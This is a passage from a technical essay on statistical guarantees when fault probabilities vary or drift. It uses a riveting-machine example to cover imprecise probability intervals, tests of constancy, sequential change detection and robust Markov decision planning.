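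To get an upper limit, the verifier has to assume more, for example that the fault probability is constant within each group. The confidence intervals for the two groups are then about [0.18, 0.22] and [0.78, 0.82], so both lie within [0.18, 0.82]. If the probabilities may vary with time, this range gives an upper bound of about 0.70 on the probability of exactly one fault in two uses, and the true probability is 0.68. Pooling all 20,000 uses would have given the interval [0.49, 0.51] and a bound of at most 0.51, which is far too low. Here the verifier has learned a valid bound even though no single fault probability holds for every use.

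This method depends on grouping the uses correctly. Suppose the second rivet's fault probability alternates between 0.7 and 0.9 from one bracket to the next. The average is still 0.8, and the log looks much the same when the engineer splits it by rivet. But in every second bracket, the probability of exactly one fault is $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.74$, which exceeds the bound of 0.70. The bound fails because the verifier still relies on all second rivets having the same fault probability, even though it no longer requires this of every use.

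If someone secretly tosses a coin before each use to decide between two fault probabilities, no rule can separate the two kinds of use without access to the tosses. If the toss affects nothing else, this is harmless because the average is the correct probability for every purpose. But the variation matters if the toss chooses the operator, and the operator with the higher fault probability also makes the brackets that will carry the heaviest loads. The engineer should then record the operator in the log and give each operator a separate state in the model. As Fröhlich and Williamson note, whether heterogeneity is hidden depends on which features the model includes. Adding the right feature can be better than widening the interval, because it may leave a narrow interval for each state.

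### Is imprecision only hidden drift?

In all these examples the machine has an exact fault probability at every use, and the verifier needs the interval only because the pattern is unknown. This suggests that every constant interval may stand in for a better model with a single probability that changes over time. De Cooman and De Bock (2021) use a betting game to examine this possibility in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*.

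Before each use, a forecaster announces an interval for the fault probability. A gambler may take any bet whose expected gain is zero or negative for every probability in that interval. The gambler starts with one unit of money and may never borrow. An infinite record of faults and successes is random for the forecasts if no computable betting strategy makes the gambler's money grow without limit along that record. The results below hold for every version of this definition that the paper considers. A wider interval allows fewer bets, so a record that is random for one interval is also random for any interval that contains it. Every record is random for [0, 1], because no bet allowed under that forecast can make money.

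De Cooman and De Bock prove that if a record is random for forecasts that alternate between $p$ and $q$, with $p<q$, then it is random for a constant interval exactly when the interval contains $[p,q]$. Such an interval contains both forecasts, so it allows no bets that they don't already allow. An interval that leaves out $p$ or $q$ fails because the gambler can choose to bet only on every second outcome, when the forecast is an omitted value.

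For example, suppose the forecaster always announces [0.3, 0.8] for the machine that heats up, whose fault probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The gambler bets only on first rivets and multiplies the stake by 8/7 after a success and by 2/3 after a fault. The game allows this bet because the expected factor is $0.7\times\tfrac87+0.3\times\tfrac23=1$ if the fault probability is 0.3 and less than 1 if it is higher. But first rivets have a fault probability of 0.2, so in the long run the gambler's money grows by about 2.6% per bet.

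Here the interval stands for hidden drift, and a model that recorded the rivet's position could replace the interval with two exact numbers. De Cooman and De Bock still see a practical use for the interval. They write that estimating every value of a changing parameter seems hard, but that statisticians may have more success learning its range.

There may even be no smallest interval for which a record is random. In another example, the forecasts alternate above and below ½ by $\sqrt{8/(n+33)}$, which shrinks as the number $n$ of past outcomes grows but is still about 0.03 after 10,000 outcomes. A record that is random for these forecasts is random for every constant interval that has ½ strictly inside it, however narrow. It is not random for ½ itself or for any interval that has ½ as an endpoint, because the deviations fade so slowly that a gambler can profit from them forever. A verifier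 looking for the one correct credal set would therefore not find it.

Their strongest result, Theorem 37, is that for any interval of positive width, there is a record that is random for that interval but not for any computable forecasts that are uniformly more precise. Forecasts are uniformly more precise if their widths are all smaller than the original interval's width by at least some fixed amount.

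The proof constructs such a record to defeat every possible forecasting program. There are countably many programs, so they can be listed. The construction targets the first program at every second use, the second at every fourth, the third at every eighth, and so on, so it returns to each program infinitely often. Suppose the interval is [0.2, 0.8]. The construction sets the true fault probability close to 0.8 if the targeted program forecasts [0.3, 0.5], and close to 0.2 if it forecasts [0.65, 0.8]. A program whose forecasts are always narrower than the interval by a fixed amount leaves a gap at one end or the other, so its forecasts miss the true probability by at least some fixed margin infinitely often. A gambler can exploit these errors with a computable strategy. The true probability never leaves [0.2, 0.8], so the record remains random for that interval.

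The theorem rules out replacing every constant interval with a more precise model that a computer could run. It doesn't rule out exact probabilities altogether. The construction uses an exact probability at every step, but those probabilities aren't computable.

In *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022) drop the requirement of computability and get a very different result. For every interval $[p,q]$ with $p<q$, some system of exact forecasts within the interval has exactly the same random records as the interval itself. These forecasts must vary and can't be computable. So a record is random for an interval if and only if it is random for some system of exact forecasts within it. In theory, then, one can always attribute a constant interval to an exact probability that varies within it.

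This reading has little content, however. Persiau and colleagues show that a single system of exact forecasts exists for which every record is random, including one in which the machine faults every time. No data could count against those forecasts, so they are no more informative than the interval [0, 1]. Persiau and colleagues leave open whether non-computable forecasts are philosophically acceptable, but prefer computable ones on practical grounds.

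A verifier doesn't need to know whether imprecision is real or hidden drift. Bounds computed from the interval are valid in both cases, provided that the interval is right and the semantics allows the probability to move within it. A log couldn't settle the question anyway, because both theorems are about infinite records. A program that has memorised the outcomes in a finite log can assign each of them probability 1, so a computable, precise model fits any log. The theorems clarify what a constant interval can mean, but they don't help the verifier choose one.

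### Rules chosen beforehand, and values not yet seen

An engineer who chooses a rule after seeing the outcomes can find almost any range. Selecting exactly the uses that faulted gives a frequency of 1 for any machine that has faulted. Less obvious choices cause the same problem. Suppose a machine has a constant fault probability of 0.2, and an engineer divides 2,000 uses into 100 blocks of 20. The chance that at least one block contains nine or more faults is about 63%. If that happens and the engineer uses the highest block frequency as the upper bound, the bound will be at least 0.45, more than double the true probability. That bound is too cautious, but hindsight can also make bounds too low, because an engineer who tries many ways of dividing the log and keeps one in which all the groups look alike may hide real variation.

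The remedy is to list the rules before collecting the data and divide the allowed error among them, as for the transitions of a world model. In both cases, a longer list widens the margins only modestly, provided that each rule still selects the same number of uses. Dividing the log into ever smaller groups widens the margins more, because each group's margin is then based on fewer uses.

The larger difficulty is that the list may not include a rule that isolates the dangerous uses. Fierens and Fine prove results that help with choosing a set of rules, but a finite list can't separate every possible pattern. The engineer has to rely on knowledge of the machine and include rules based on anything that could plausibly affect it, such as temperature, operator, time of day and time since the last repair.

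Even a perfect record of past fault probabilities wouldn't guarantee the range of future ones. Suppose an engineer could measure the machine's fault probability exactly on each of 30 days, and that the values for those days and the next 30 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no two values are equal, the highest of the 60 is equally likely to fall on any day, so the next 30 days have a one-half probability of including a value higher than any measured so far.

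The constant-set assumption doesn't include exchangeability, which the engineer needs to calculate even this chance. A machine's probability might stay between 0.2 and 0.8 for years and then reach 0.9 in its first heatwave. The constant-set assumption can still be true of such a machine, but only if the set included 0.9 all along. To know that before the heatwave, the verifier would need information about the machine's behavior in extreme heat, which a log from cooler years doesn't contain.

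## Can data show whether the probabilities are constant?

An engineer can test the riveting machine's log for signs that its fault probability has changed. The test assumes that the probability is constant, and rejects this hypothesis if the log would be very unlikely under every constant value. At a false-alarm level of 1%, the test rejects the hypothesis at most 1% of the time when the probability is constant, so a rejection is good evidence of change.

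Passing the test is much weaker evidence of constancy. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, give the example of a coin whose first toss has a different probability of heads from all later tosses. The probability isn't constant, but a single toss can't reveal that. Other changes may be too small or too recent to show up, so passing is at most evidence against changes that were large enough and lasted long enough for the test to detect.

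Passing a test for constant probabilities also provides no evidence about what happens after the log ends. Suppose one machine has a fault probability of 0.2 forever, while another has 0.2 for its first 10,000 uses and 0.8 from then on. Every possible log of the first 10,000 uses has the same probability under both, so any test of such a log rejects constancy equally often for both machines.

### Why an ordinary betting score can't detect change

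Engineers often want to check for change as data arrive, and much recent work does this with bets. In the betting construction of a confidence sequence, a gambler bets against one candidate value of the fault probability, but rejecting the hypothesis that the probability is constant requires evidence against all constant values at once.

One natural tool is a test supermartingale, a score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, then after any history, the score's expected value at the next use is no higher than its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the engineer can reject the hypothesis if that happens.

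Ramdas and colleagues prove that no such score can detect a departure from constancy. Let $M$ be the score after some history, and let $M_F$ and $M_S$ be its values if the next use is a fault or a success. The hypothesis includes every constant $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the score must satisfy

$$p\,M_F+(1-p)\,M_S\le M\qquad\text{for every such }p.$$

Letting $p$ approach 1 gives $M_F\le M$, and letting it approach 0 gives $M_S\le M$. The score can't rise whatever happens next, so it never exceeds 1.

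Their more general explanation uses the fork-convex hull of a set of laws. A fork follows one law up to some time and then, depending on what has happened, either continues with it or switches to another law in the set, perhaps at random. The hull contains every law that a finite number of forks can produce, and the closed hull adds the limits of such laws. For example, forks between constant fault probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 can produce the machine with the attentive mechanic, whose fault probability is 0.2 after a fault and 0.8 after a success.

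The supermartingale condition concerns only the next step, so a score that meets it under each of the original laws also meets it when the process switches between them. The score is therefore valid for the whole closed hull of those laws. When the original laws are all the constant probabilities, the closed hull contains every process with two outcomes, including those whose probabilities change.

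Allowing a switch after any history also turns fixed probabilities into history-dependent ones. If the constant values are restricted to [0.2, 0.8], the closed hull is the set of history-dependent processes for that interval. Ramdas and colleagues point out that fork-convexity is closely related to rectangularity, the property that robust decision models rely on. The backward calculation and the supermartingale both lose the constancy assumption because they work one step at a time. A supermartingale for the restricted hypothesis can still grow if the fault probability leaves [0.2, 0.8], so it can test whether the probability stays in the interval, but not whether it is constant there.

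### A score that can

Ramdas and colleagues get around this with an e-process, a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 under every law in the hypothesis, whatever rule the engineer uses to decide when to stop. This limit applies to the expected value calculated at the start, so the score may be expected to grow after some histories. Under each of these laws, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is still at most 1%.

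Suppose the engineer suspects that the machine strictly alternates, starting with a fault. The score is the probability of the data if this suspicion is correct, divided by the highest probability that any constant $p$ gives them. After one fault the score is 1, because $p=1$ also makes that fault certain. After a fault and then a success, the best constant is $p=0.5$, which gives the data a probability of 0.25, so the score is 4. Any other pair of outcomes makes the score 0.

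If the fault probability is a constant $p$, the expected score after two uses is $4p(1-p)$, which is at most 1. But after a fault at the first use, the expected score at the next use is $4(1-p)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $p<0.75$. The score is therefore not a supermartingale, and the negative result doesn't apply to it. The score is still valid because a constant $p$ that makes the first fault likely makes the following success unlikely. If the probability could change from 1 to 0 after the fault, the score would reach 4 every time. If faults and successes keep alternating, the score passes 100 at the seventh use.

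The full method doesn't require such a specific suspicion. Its numerator averages the probability of the data over all Markov chains in which the fault probability depends on the previous outcome:

$$R_t=\frac{\text{average probability of the data over these chains}}{\max_p\;p^{k}(1-p)^{t-k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of faults in $t$ uses. The score grows exponentially if faults are more or less frequent after a fault than after a success. For the machine with the mechanic, the logarithm of the score gains about 0.19 per use, less a cost of roughly $\ln t$ for not knowing the two probabilities in advance. It typically passes 100 after about 45 uses. The same machine's pooled counts led to a false assurance after 2,000 uses, so an engineer who keeps the order of the outcomes could have found the problem long before then.

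The score can also respond to a change in probability that doesn't depend on the previous outcome. In one simulation, the probability was 0.1 for 5,000 tosses and 0.4 for the next 5,000. The score fell during the first half but exceeded $10^{20}$ by the end. The score rose because a 1 is more likely to come from the second half, where the next toss is also more likely to be a 1. Over the whole record, the frequency of 1s is about 0.34 after a 1 and 0.22 after a 0. If the probability then stayed at 0.4 for long enough, the early tosses would become a negligible part of the record and the score would shrink again. The engineer should therefore reject as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

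This version of the score misses some obvious patterns. If the machine repeats two faults and then two successes forever, a fault follows half of all faults and half of all successes, so the score goes to zero. A score based on the previous two outcomes would detect the pattern. Ramdas and colleagues show how to average the scores for every number of previous outcomes, but no test can detect every possible departure from constancy.

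### Varying outcomes under a constant law

Ramdas and colleagues also applied their score to 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London and strongly rejected the hypothesis that wet and dry days are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of the sequence. This doesn't show that the transition probabilities changed, because a Markov chain in which rain tends to follow rain violates exchangeability even if its transition probabilities are constant.

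The implications of rejecting constant probabilities therefore depend on what the world model's states include. The machine with the mechanic has constant fault probabilities once the state includes the previous outcome, so a rejection there is a reason to add that outcome to the state rather than abandon stationarity.

Tests for "stationarity" from time-series analysis can also mislead. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a strictly stationary process, whose joint distributions don't change when shifted in time, from a transition law that stays the same over time. Once the machine with the mechanic has reached its long-run behavior, its outcomes are strictly stationary, even though its probability of a fault from *ready* still changes with history.

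### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the riveting machine has long had a fault probability of 0.02, and wear suddenly raises it to 0.03. An engineer who knows both values can use a likelihood ratio as the score, multiplying it by $0.03/0.02=1.5$ after each fault and by $0.97/0.98\approx0.990$ after each success. After the change, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.02}+0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.98}\approx0.0022$$

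per use. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two laws, and its unit, when calculated with natural logarithms, is the nat. Evidence of 100 to 1 requires $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats, so it takes about $4.6/0.0022\approx2{,}100$ uses. During that time the machine produces about 21 more faults than it would have at the old rate.

This calculation divides the required evidence by its average growth. It assumes the score starts at 1 when the change happens and ignores any overshoot past 100. Individual delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1,500 uses. The table gives the same approximation for other sudden rises from 0.02, using a score designed for each rise.

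| New fault probability | Nats per use | Uses to reach 100 to 1 | Extra faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 280 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0.0022 | 2,100 | 21 |
| 0.025 | 0.0006 | 7,800 | 39 |

When the rise is small, halving it roughly quadruples the delay and so doubles the number of extra faults. A smaller change can therefore do more total harm before anyone notices it. If a single fault would be a disaster, even the short delay in the top row may be too long, and a certificate that relies on a monitor has to account for harm during the delay.

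These scores don't require the old probability to be constant. The expected factor is 1 when the fault probability is 0.02 and less than 1 when it is lower. Each score is therefore a supermartingale under any process whose fault probability never exceeds 0.02, even if that probability depends on the process's history. A verifier who needs only that upper limit can test it without checking whether the probability varies below it.

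### When the change time and the new law are unknown

An engineer rarely knows when a change will happen. A score that starts with the first use may lose almost all its value before the change and then take a long time to recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general way to start a new score at every possible change time. In the simplest version, a new gambler enters before each use with one unit of money, and the engineer raises an alarm when the gamblers' total reaches a threshold $A$. If there is no change, the expected total at the alarm is at most the expected number of uses so far, so the average time to a false alarm is at least $A$ uses.

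That guarantee is weaker than a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, because a detector with a finite average time to a false alarm is certain to raise one eventually. To limit the chance over an unlimited lifetime, the engineer can give later gamblers less money so that the total handed out never exceeds one unit. The detector then takes longer to detect late changes.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, extend this method to cases where the engineer knows neither the old law nor the new one. If $M^R_{s:t}$ is the money at time $t$ of a gambler who started at time $s$ and bets against a constant law $R$, their basic detector uses

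$$D_t=\inf_R\sum_{s=1}^{t}M^R_{s:t}.$$

The alarm sounds only when the gamblers have accumulated enough evidence against every constant law. Gamblers who started after the change can refute the old law but not the new one, because all their data come from it. The detector therefore also needs the gamblers who started before the change.

When the change comes late enough, the delay is approximately $\ln A$ divided by the divergence, as in the riveting machine calculation. In simulations of normally distributed measurements whose mean rose from 0 to 1 after 500 observations, with $A=1{,}000$, the average delay was 17.3 observations. The approximation gives 13.8, and an earlier method based on repeated confidence sequences had an average delay of 28.5.

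Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm adds roughly the logarithm of the change time to the required evidence. If the fault probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after 10,000 uses, the leading terms give a detection delay of $(\ln100+\ln10{,}000)/0.0022\approx6{,}200$ uses, or about 62 more faults than the old rate would produce. The smaller terms lengthen this delay.

An early change may escape detection forever. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, the chance of ever detecting a change from law $P$ to law $Q$ at time $T$ is at most

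$$\frac{T\,D(P\,\|\,Q)+\ln2}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where $D$ is the divergence. If the riveting machine changes from 0.02 to 0.03 after 1,000 uses and $\alpha$ is 1%, this limit is about 57%. After 100 uses it is only 19%. Waiting longer can't raise the limit, because later data only confirm the new probability, and the evidence that it was once lower all comes from before the change. The result doesn't apply if the engineer knows from another source that the original probability was 0.02.

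### Ranking new data against old

Conformal test martingales do not require specifying the data's distribution before or after a change. They rank each new observation among the observations so far and turn the rank into a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as a bet against the numbers having this distribution.

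For example, suppose the riveting machine has had 980 successes and 19 faults, and then faults again. If faults rank above successes, the new fault gets a random number between 0.98 and 1. When faults become more frequent, more than 2% of the numbers fall in this range, and a gambler who bets on high numbers makes money.

This doesn't contradict the negative result about supermartingales, because the gambler bets using only the ranks. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale that uses the full data is almost surely constant under exchangeability, but restricting the information makes useful martingales possible.

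The usual versions can be very slow to react to a late change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay is at least about 9% as long as the time before the change, because the gambler keeps losing money until the change occurs. A change after a million observations would go unnoticed for at least about 90,000 more. The paper's restarted version spreads the starting money over all possible change times, which reduces the delay to roughly $\ln T$ divided by the divergence. In one simulation, it detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the standard method. The theory assumes that the laws before and after the change are unknown but that each is constant.

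For a Markov world model, the engineer can apply such a test separately to the outcomes of each state-action pair, since these are independent draws if the law is constant. Other methods test the transitions directly. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) covers chains whose next state may depend on several previous ones. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) sums a learned score over the transitions, and its bound on the expected delay is again essentially the alarm threshold divided by the score's average growth after the change.

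### Tests for decision processes

Actions complicate the problem because a change in policy alters the data even when the law stays the same. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for data that have already been collected. It tests whether the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on, changes over time. For each candidate change time, the test estimates this function separately from the data before and after that time and compares the two estimates. The test statistic is the largest weighted difference over all candidate times, and simulated random errors show how large it would be without a change.

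Li and colleagues simulated 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, with a change in either the transition law or the reward at step 50. They repeated each experiment 100 times. Their tests kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5%. The tests detected changes more often with more trajectories and with more data from before the change. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones.

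The transition law can change without affecting the optimal Q-function, which is a limitation for a verifier. Suppose a robot gets the same reward for delivering a parcel by a safe route or a dangerous one, and both routes take equally long. If the transition law changes so that the robot ends up on the dangerous route more often, its expected reward stays the same but the probability of harm rises. Li and colleagues leave testing the transition and reward functions themselves to future research.

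Their main purpose was to find the most recent stretch of data suitable for learning a policy. *DARLING* (2026) similarly adds change detection to a learning algorithm for decision processes that stay constant between changes. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps detection separate from adaptation, using an alarm to signal when past experience should be used with caution.

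### Slow drift and rarely visited states

A slow change is hard to detect because a constant probability between the starting and final values fits the data almost as well. Suppose the riveting machine's fault probability rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.03 over 10,000 uses. Even a test that used the exact path of the drift would give only about 1.7 nats of evidence on average against a constant 0.025, or odds of 5.5 to 1. If the probability instead jumped from 0.02 to 0.03 halfway through, the evidence would average about 5.2 nats, or more than 170 to 1, although both changes would produce about 50 more faults than a constant 0.02.

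If the steady drift continues at the same rate, the evidence reaches 100 to 1 after about 14,000 uses and about 100 extra faults. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 63,000 uses and 200 extra faults. These figures assume that the log begins when the drift does. A long earlier record at 0.02 would help, but a gambler who doesn't know the path of the drift would need more evidence.

Rarely visited states delay detection for a simpler reason: only visits to a state provide evidence about its transition probabilities. Saha and Ramdas make this explicit for a chain with two states, 0 and 1. If the probabilities of moving to state 1 change from $p_0$ to $p_1$ in state 0 and from $q_0$ to $q_1$ in state 1, the average evidence per step after the change is

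$$\pi(0)\,D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)+\pi(1)\,D(q_1\,\|\,q_0),$$

where $\pi(0)$ and $\pi(1)$ are the long-run fractions of time that the chain spends in each state after the change.

Suppose the riveting machine runs at full speed in only one use out of 100, and only its full-speed fault probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Evidence of 100 to 1 requires 2,100 full-speed uses, or about 210,000 uses in total. If the engineer monitors 10,000 transitions and wants a total false-alarm probability of 1%, each transition's score must reach a million to one, which takes about 6,200 full-speed uses, or 620,000 uses in total.

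Combining all states into one statistic doesn't remove the problem. One of Li and colleagues' statistics averages the estimated change over the state-action pairs in the data, so rare pairs have little effect on it. Another takes the largest change relative to its standard error, which gives less weight to pairs with poor estimates. This keeps noise in those pairs from hiding real changes elsewhere, but it also makes a real change in a rare pair harder to find. In a system that works well, the states just before an accident are usually among the rarest in the log.

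## What can be guaranteed when the probabilities drift slowly?

If the riveting machine's fault probability rises slowly from 0.02, a monitor may need thousands of uses to detect the change. A verifier who expects this drift can instead account for it in the bound from the start, by assuming a limit on how much the probability changes. Constancy is the special case in which that limit is zero. At the other extreme, the constant-set assumption lets the probability take any value in its interval at each use.

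Researchers have studied several limits between these extremes. Some restrict the change at each step or the total change over a period. Others restrict the number of steps at which the probabilities are abnormal, or the distance between the training and deployment distributions. These limits permit quite different changes in the probabilities, so they support different bounds.

### How much past data to use

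Suppose the fault probability changes by at most $\delta$ from one use to the next, and an engineer estimates its latest value from the last $w$ uses. The frequency of faults in this window has the usual sampling error. It also has a drift error, because older uses had different fault probabilities. The probability $i$ uses ago was within $i\delta$ of the latest one, so the average over the window is within

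$$\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}i\delta=\frac{\delta(w-1)}{2}$$

of the latest value. Adding Hoeffding's margin for a PAC interval gives a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2w}}+\frac{\delta(w-1)}{2}.$$

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes the same trade-off for a distribution that changes over time and is sampled only once per time step.

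With $\delta=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the best window is about 640 uses. The sampling error is then 0.064 and the drift error 0.032, so the half-width is about 0.096. Older records can't reduce the half-width, however many there are. A window of the last 10,000 uses would cut the sampling error to 0.016 but raise the drift error to 0.5.

| Largest change per use | Best window | Half-width for the latest use | Added to cover the next 500 uses |
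|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 140 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 640 | 0.096 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 14,000 | 0.021 | 0.0005 |

The half-width at the best window is roughly proportional to the cube root of $\delta$, so halving it requires a drift eight times slower.

The guarantee is much weaker for rarely visited states, because the probabilities keep drifting between visits. If the probabilities change by up to 0.0001 per time step and the system visits a state once every 100 steps, they can change by 0.01 from one visit to the next. The best window is then about 30 visits and the interval's half-width is 0.44, so the interval provides almost no information.

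### Certificates that expire

An interval for the latest use must be widened to cover later uses. After another 500 uses, the fault probability may have moved by a further 0.05, so an interval that covers all of them needs a half-width of about 0.146. If the machine faulted in 20% of the last 640 uses, the upper limit on its fault probability is 0.296 now and 0.346 after 500 more uses. If a safety rule allows a fault probability of at most 0.35 at any use, the verifier can certify the machine for about 540 more uses, but not beyond that, even if the machine has not changed.

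A certificate that rests on a drift limit therefore needs an expiry date. Better data would postpone the date but not remove it. Even if the engineer knew today's fault probability exactly, a drift of 0.0001 per use could raise it from 0 to 1 over 10,000 uses, so over an unlimited life the drift limit alone does not rule out any fault probability. The engineer can renew the certificate with newer records, but has to divide the allowed error probability among the renewals.

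### Planning against a limited rate of change

For a world model with many states, the verifier can give each future step its own credal sets, which widen with time, and run the backward calculation through them. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plan in this way. Their planner knows the current transition law, which they call a snapshot, but not how it will evolve. They assume that

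$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'|,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two next states one unit apart, this is simply the change in the probability of either, and $L_p$ plays the part of $\delta$.

Under this assumption, the transition probabilities at one step constrain those at the next, which makes the exact worst case hard to compute. Lecarpentier and Rachelson therefore require only that the probabilities at time $t$ lie within $L_p|t-t_0|$ of the snapshot taken at $t_0$. The resulting sets include every permitted drift, so an exact calculation with them gives a safe bound, but they also include many sudden jumps that the drift limit forbids.

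The relaxed sets can give much looser bounds. If the riveting machine's fault probability is exactly 0.5 now and changes by at most 0.0001 per use, it lies between 0.2 and 0.8 after 3,000 uses. The relaxed sets allow it to be 0.2 for one rivet and 0.8 for the next, so the upper bound on the probability of exactly one fault in a two-rivet bracket is 0.68, or 0.80 if the second probability can depend on whether the first rivet was faulty. But the probability can differ by only 0.0001 between neighbouring uses, so the true bound is about 0.50. To recover it, the verifier has to include the current fault probability in the state.

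Two of the paper's shortcuts aren't safe for certificates. The first is a formula for the worst distribution within a given distance, which moves probability to the worst next state from all the others in proportion. This is exact with two next states but can miss the worst case with three. Suppose three next states, each one unit from the others, have values 0, 5 and 10 and probability ⅓ each, and drift can move 0.1 of the probability. The formula lowers the expected value from 5 to 4.25, while moving the 0.1 directly from the best state to the worst lowers it to 4. A verifier can find the true minimum with a small linear program.

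The second shortcut is a limit on how much a policy's discounted value can differ between two snapshots. It does not account for how a small change compounds over many steps. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks for good, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the chance of breaking rises from 0 to 0.01 per step, the value falls from 10 to about 9.2, a drop of roughly 0.8, but the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.1.

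The planning idea worked well in their experiment. A robot in a grid could cross a shorter bridge on the right or a longer one on the left, with holes beside both. At first every move succeeded, but one or both bridges became slippery over time. A planner that treated the snapshot as permanent always headed right, and did badly when the right bridge was the one that became slippery. The cautious planner headed left, and its results varied less across the different ways the bridges could change. Its search tree grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and here it searched only six steps ahead.

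### A budget for the whole period

A limit per step suits gradual wear but not a component that occasionally snaps. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, limit the total change over $T$ steps instead:

$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. The changes can use up this budget in one jump or in thousands of small steps, but they can't depend on the controller's policy. For the riveting machine, a rise in the fault probability means an equal fall in the success probability, so a budget of 0.1 allows the fault probability to move by 0.05 in total.

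Old data remain useful under such a budget. If the budget covers both the records and the deployment, the fault probability at any moment is within 0.05 of its average over the records. With 20,000 recorded uses, the half-width is $0.012+0.05\approx0.06$ and stays there until the period ends. But the assumption is much stronger than it looks, because a drift of 0.0001 per use could add up to a total movement of about 2 over the same records. Extending the period usually means enlarging the budget, so this certificate is also valid only for a limited time.

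A budget also limits how much the fault probability can go back and forth. Switching between 0.2 and 0.8 at each of ten uses, which was the worst time-varying pattern for a machine that never repeats an outcome, moves the probability by 5.4 in total. Widening the interval alone doesn't take this limit into account. The verifier would have to track how much of the budget remains.

Cheung and colleagues use the budget to design a learning algorithm that estimates the law from a sliding window of recent observations. They found that an obvious version can fail badly, because a window that spans a change mixes observations from different laws, and the resulting model may resemble none of them. In their example, the estimated time needed to travel between two states grows in proportion to the window length, although it was short under every law that held. They address this by widening the confidence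 sets beyond what sampling error requires. The same mixing could mislead a verifier, for example by making a harmful state look much harder to reach than it ever was.

### A limited number of bad steps

Sometimes the normal transition law is well known and the danger comes from occasional disturbances, such as a storm on a helicopter's route. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from a nominal law $p^0$ and a credal set for each state, and let nature depart from the nominal law at most $D$ times. In one version, nature decides in advance which states will have abnormal parameters. Finding out whether any policy achieves a required reward is then NP-hard, even if each credal set is a line segment. In the adaptive version, nature decides during the run when to use its departures, and the problem becomes easy. For a given controller and a harmful event, the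 backward calculation only has to keep track of the number $d$ of departures left:

$$v_t(x,d)=\max\Big\{\sum_y p^0(y\mid x)\,v_{t+1}(y,d),\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{T}_x}\sum_y q(y)\,v_{t+1}(y,d-1)\Big\}.$$

When $d=0$, only the nominal law remains.

This may not help for a single bracket. Suppose the riveting machine normally has a fault probability of 0.2 and a disturbance can raise it to 0.8. One departure is enough to reach the worst case, in which the fault probability rises for the second rivet only if the first succeeded. The probability of exactly one fault is then $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.8=0.80$, the same as if departures were possible at every use.

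Limiting the number of disturbances matters a great deal over many brackets. Suppose each of 2,000 uses is disturbed independently with probability 0.01. A theorem by Mannor and colleagues then implies that, with probability at least 99%, at most 35 uses are disturbed. With 35 disturbances, the expected number of one-fault brackets among 1,000 can rise from 320 to 341, while with unlimited disturbances it could rise to 800. The limit of 35 assumes that the disturbances are independent and that their probability is known. A heatwave that affects 200 uses in a row would violate independence.

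In the adaptive version, the controller learns after each step whether nature departed from the nominal law. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, questions how a controller that sees only the states could know this. It could tell if the next state were impossible under the nominal law, and Mannor and colleagues point to external signs such as the storm. The question matters to a verifier designing a controller, but not to one checking a controller that ignores the number of departures so far, because then only nature uses that number.

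Grand-Clément's notes also cover a generalisation called k-rectangularity, for problems in which each state occurs at most once. Nature's past choices may restrict its future ones, but they must leave at most $k$ different sets of future possibilities for any group of states. Ordinary rectangular sets have $k=1$, and a limit of $D$ departures has $k=D+1$. If the verifier adds the current set of possibilities to the state, it can use the backward calculation again. A limit on change per step is harder to handle exactly, because every possible value of the current fault probability leaves a different range for the next one. No finite $k$ is therefore enough unless the verifier rounds the probabilities to a grid.

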